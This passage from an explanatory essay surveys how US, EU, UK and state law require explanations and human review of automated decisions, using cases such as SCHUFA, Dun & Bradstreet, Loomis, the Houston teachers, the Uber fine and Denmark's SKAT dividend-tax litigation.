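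Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network has no such points, so the lender needs another way to find the reasons. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, wrote that a lender must not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In the Bureau's view, post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that uses them must be able to confirm that they are accurate, which may be impossible with some models.

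In a second circular, in September 2023, the Bureau warned lenders against just ticking the closest reason on its sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops and what she buys, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason.

The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so a lender with an opaque model has to meet it whatever the status of the two circulars. The circulars set out how the Bureau read the existing law, and its leaders can withdraw such documents without changing that law, as they did with 67 pieces of guidance in May 2025.

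American law therefore makes no exception for a lender that cannot identify the reasons for its decision. An applicant can sue for her losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but to win she would have to discover that the reasons in her letter were inaccurate, which the letter will not show. Lenders also have a strong incentive to treat the output of SHAP or a similar method as the actual reasons. They may then send many letters giving specific reasons without anyone establishing how many are accurate. Regulators could find out by rerunning the lenders' models.

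### The European dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 also entitles the person to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

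Scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in a 2017 article, pointing out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in Recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. They read Article 15 as requiring only a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decision.

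Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps the person do something, such as contest the decision. On their reading, Article 15 itself provides a right to explanation, whatever it is called. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought the right, even if it existed, might not help people much because it would be hard to use against machine-learning systems.

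The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a position closer to that of Selbst and Powles. In OQ's case against SCHUFA, it decided that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, in which case the company that calculates the score has the duties in Articles 15 and 22. The Court did not decide what SCHUFA had to tell OQ, but one of its advisers, Advocate General Pikamäe, did address this. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) quotes his view that people should learn both how the company calculates the score and "the reasons for a certain result".

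In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result, and that a general description of credit scoring would not be enough.

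Giving CK the formula would not be enough either. The GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible, and the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. An expert could use the formula and her data to recalculate the score, but CK still would not know whether her age, her address or an unpaid bill had counted against her. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

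This suggestion matters for opaque models because a company can produce a counterfactual for any model it can run. The Dutch authority is stricter. It wants organisations to supplement counterfactuals where necessary, and it doubts that any existing technique is sufficient for an opaque model. The Court has not decided a case in which the company could run its model but could not state the principles behind the result. If a national court asks it about such a case, the answer will probably depend on whether "principles actually applied" means something a person could put into words or only how the output responds to the inputs.

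Counterfactuals can expose a bad rule. The Dutch draft mentions a man in Finland who asked why he was refused a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. His case started a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms.

Courts and regulators have also criticized unclear wording in explanations. The Dutch authority cites an Amsterdam court that considered words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear. The authority's example of a bad letter tells a loan applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". A better letter would tell her that the amount she asked to borrow influenced the refusal most.

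### Trade secrets

SCHUFA had refused OQ's request by citing trade secrecy, and Dun & Bradstreet raised the same objection. The Court of Justice held that a company must show the information it wants to protect to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides by weighing the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. Austrian law had generally ruled out access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that a country may not decide the question in advance for all cases.

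This is a reasonable compromise, because an examiner can see the weights without the company's competitors seeing them. But it only helps people who are prepared to go to a regulator or a court. The Dutch authority would put more of the burden on the company. Under its draft, a company cannot withhold anything because of a general worry about business interests. If it has a genuine secret, it must still explain as much as it can and tell the person that the explanation is incomplete, why it is incomplete, and that she can complain or go to court.

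The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not help when nobody understands the model, because the company then has no secret to hand over. An authority that received all the weights might be no better able than the company to tell CK what had counted against her, but it could run the model on altered versions of her file. SCHUFA's older kind of score was easier to deal with. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual scores.

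### Decisions that a person makes with AI advice

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover most decisions in which a person plays a real part. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these. It lets someone ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. AlgoSoc gives the example of software that selects people for officials to investigate for fraud. The officials make the final decision, so the GDPR right often does not apply, but Article 86 might.

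Article 86 applies only to systems in the areas on the Act's high-risk list, such as employment, education, public benefits or law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A system in a listed area is not considered high-risk if it only performs a narrow or preparatory task without materially influencing the decision. AlgoSoc worries that companies will use this exception for systems that should be considered high-risk.

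An organisation may be able to satisfy Article 86 without understanding its model. For example, an official could write that the software rated an application as high-risk, and that she then found two undeclared bank accounts and stopped the benefit because of them. Those would be the main elements of the decision, and the citizen could dispute them. If the official had only the rating, she could explain much less.

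The start date of the Article 86 right to an explanation has become less clear. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, gives it as 2 August 2026. Amendments have since postponed the requirements for listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, the date National Law Review reported in August. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those requirements, so its date may not have moved with them. Someone who asked for an explanation today might first have to argue about whether the right had taken effect.

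Article 22 may change too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning it from a right of the individual into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on software alone even if a person could have made the same decision. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government has warned that some of the proposed changes to EU data law threaten core principles of data protection.

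### Telling people and giving them a reviewer

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a company automate significant decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests, a ground not available in the EU. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that this is lawful only if the company informs people about the decisions and gives them a way to contest them, including human review. Stricter rules remain for decisions based on health data and other sensitive information.

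California will impose similar requirements through different rules. From January 2027, its privacy regulations will require companies that use software in place of human judgement for decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education or health care to warn people beforehand. Companies will generally have to let people opt out, but can often instead let them appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. People will also be able to ask how the software used their data to produce its output, though companies will not have to reveal trade secrets.

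Colorado passed a broader law on AI in 2024, postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement is also due to begin in January 2027. It leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, so a person who never received a proper notice or review would depend on the attorney general to take up her case.

Laws like these have a practical advantage over a demand for explanations, because a company can comply with them whatever model it uses. They can also provide a hearing for someone like the applicant who had been in hospital. But their value depends largely on what counts as a review. In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it. Under California's rules, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, examines it together with other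 relevant information and can change the decision, so someone who approves whatever an opaque score recommends would not count.

People also have to know they can ask. In the Dutch authority's survey, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. A company that reviews only the decisions people complain about can therefore leave most of its mistakes uncorrected, whereas American lenders must state their reasons, or offer to provide them, for every refusal.

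### Loomis and the Houston teachers

When a public body uses a secret score, American courts ask whether it gave the affected person due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state took away her liberty or property. Courts reached different results in two well-known cases.

Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because its formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the facts used to calculate the score, many of which came from public records or his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that a judge may not let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report that contains a score to warn the judge that the formula is secret and that the score describes groups, not individuals.

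The court did not examine the formula, so it did not decide whether COMPAS was accurate or fair. It also did not approve sentencing by score alone. Because the formula was secret, Loomis served his sentence without learning how the program had weighed his answers. The warnings do not solve the problem Strandburg describes, because the judge still does not know what the score already includes.

Houston's school district rated teachers with a formula that estimated how much each one had improved pupils' test results. The district could use the ratings as grounds for dismissal, but the company that owned the formula kept it secret. The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let one of its claims go forward because teachers who could not check their ratings had no meaningful way to show that the ratings were wrong.

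Even if the company had published everything, a teacher who proved an error in her data could still have been left with the same rating. Each teacher's rating depended on those of the others, as Ana's post depended on Ben's commute. The district had told teachers that it would not correct a mistake in one rating after the analysis was finished, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis and other teachers' ratings might change.

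The judge thought the right remedy would be to stop the district from using the ratings in this way, and he did not order the company to reveal its secret. He did not find that any rating was wrong. He also rejected the union's argument that using the ratings was irrational, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The district settled in October 2017, before trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of ratings they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

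The cases differ partly in how much the score mattered. The Wisconsin judge could point to other reasons for the sentence, whereas in Houston a low rating could be the reason a teacher lost her job. Neither court required anyone to explain the formula, but the Houston ruling made it risky to base a dismissal on a formula that nobody outside the company could check.

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The case began when more than 170 French drivers complained through a human-rights organisation, and it went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the investigation. According to its statement *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, with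 no human involvement. This went on from 2018 to 2022. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers lost income. The authority has not published its own figure. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, below the maximum of 4%.

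The authority objected that no person had looked at each driver's case before the driver's income stopped. Opacity in the strict sense had little to do with the case, since a rule that removes drivers whose ratings stay low is easy to state and understand. The authority did not decide that ratings are a bad basis for removing drivers, or that Uber would have been allowed to use a more complicated model with better explanations. A company with a fully readable model could break Article 22 in the same way.

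Uber has appealed, so the findings may not stand. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. Even if Uber pays the full fine, the drivers will not receive the money. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped them obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for them. Meanwhile, the drivers have lived with the consequences of a decision that the authority considers illegal, some of them for eight years.

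### Denmark's tax authority

An organisation can also lose its own money because it cannot give a reason for what its system did. Between 2012 and 2015, Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax, worth about £1.4 billion. Traders had bought and sold shares around the day a dividend fell due, which made it unclear who owned them and allowed more than one party to reclaim tax that had been paid once. SKAT sued in London, arguing that the claimants had deceived it.

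To win a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation in English law, SKAT, the Danish tax authority, had to show that someone dishonestly made a false statement and that it relied on the statement. Mr Justice Andrew Baker dismissed SKAT's claims in the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025). On reliance, *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, explains that the employee who processed the refund claims did not have to consider whether the statements in them were true, and that the largely automated system paid any refund claim that arrived in the correct form.

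English law accepts that a computer system can rely on a statement even if no person reads it. Suppose a shop's website sends out goods when a customer enters card details, and it was designed on the assumption that the customer has the right to use the card. The shop could argue that a thief had deceived it through the website. SKAT produced no evidence that anyone had designed its system on a similar assumption. The judge described its controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and found that these controls, not any false statement, had caused the payments.

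SKAT's system paid when the form was complete, a rule anybody could have followed, so it was not opaque. But SKAT had no link between that rule and whether the form's contents were true, much as MYCIN had a rule about tetracycline without the reason for it. Dechert expects companies with opaque AI systems to face the same difficulty, because they may be unable to show which inputs a payment depended on. That seems likely, although a company could provide some of this evidence by rerunning its model without the false statement and showing that it would then have rejected the payment. The court did not consider an opaque system.

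Dechert goes further and warns that an inadequate system "will be fatal" to such a claim. The judgment supports this less strongly than the warning suggests, because SKAT also lost on other grounds. According to 3VB (2025), a barristers' chambers that acted for the defence, the judge also found that the claimants had never made the statements SKAT accused them of making. SKAT would have lost on that point even with perfect records of how its system worked. The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.
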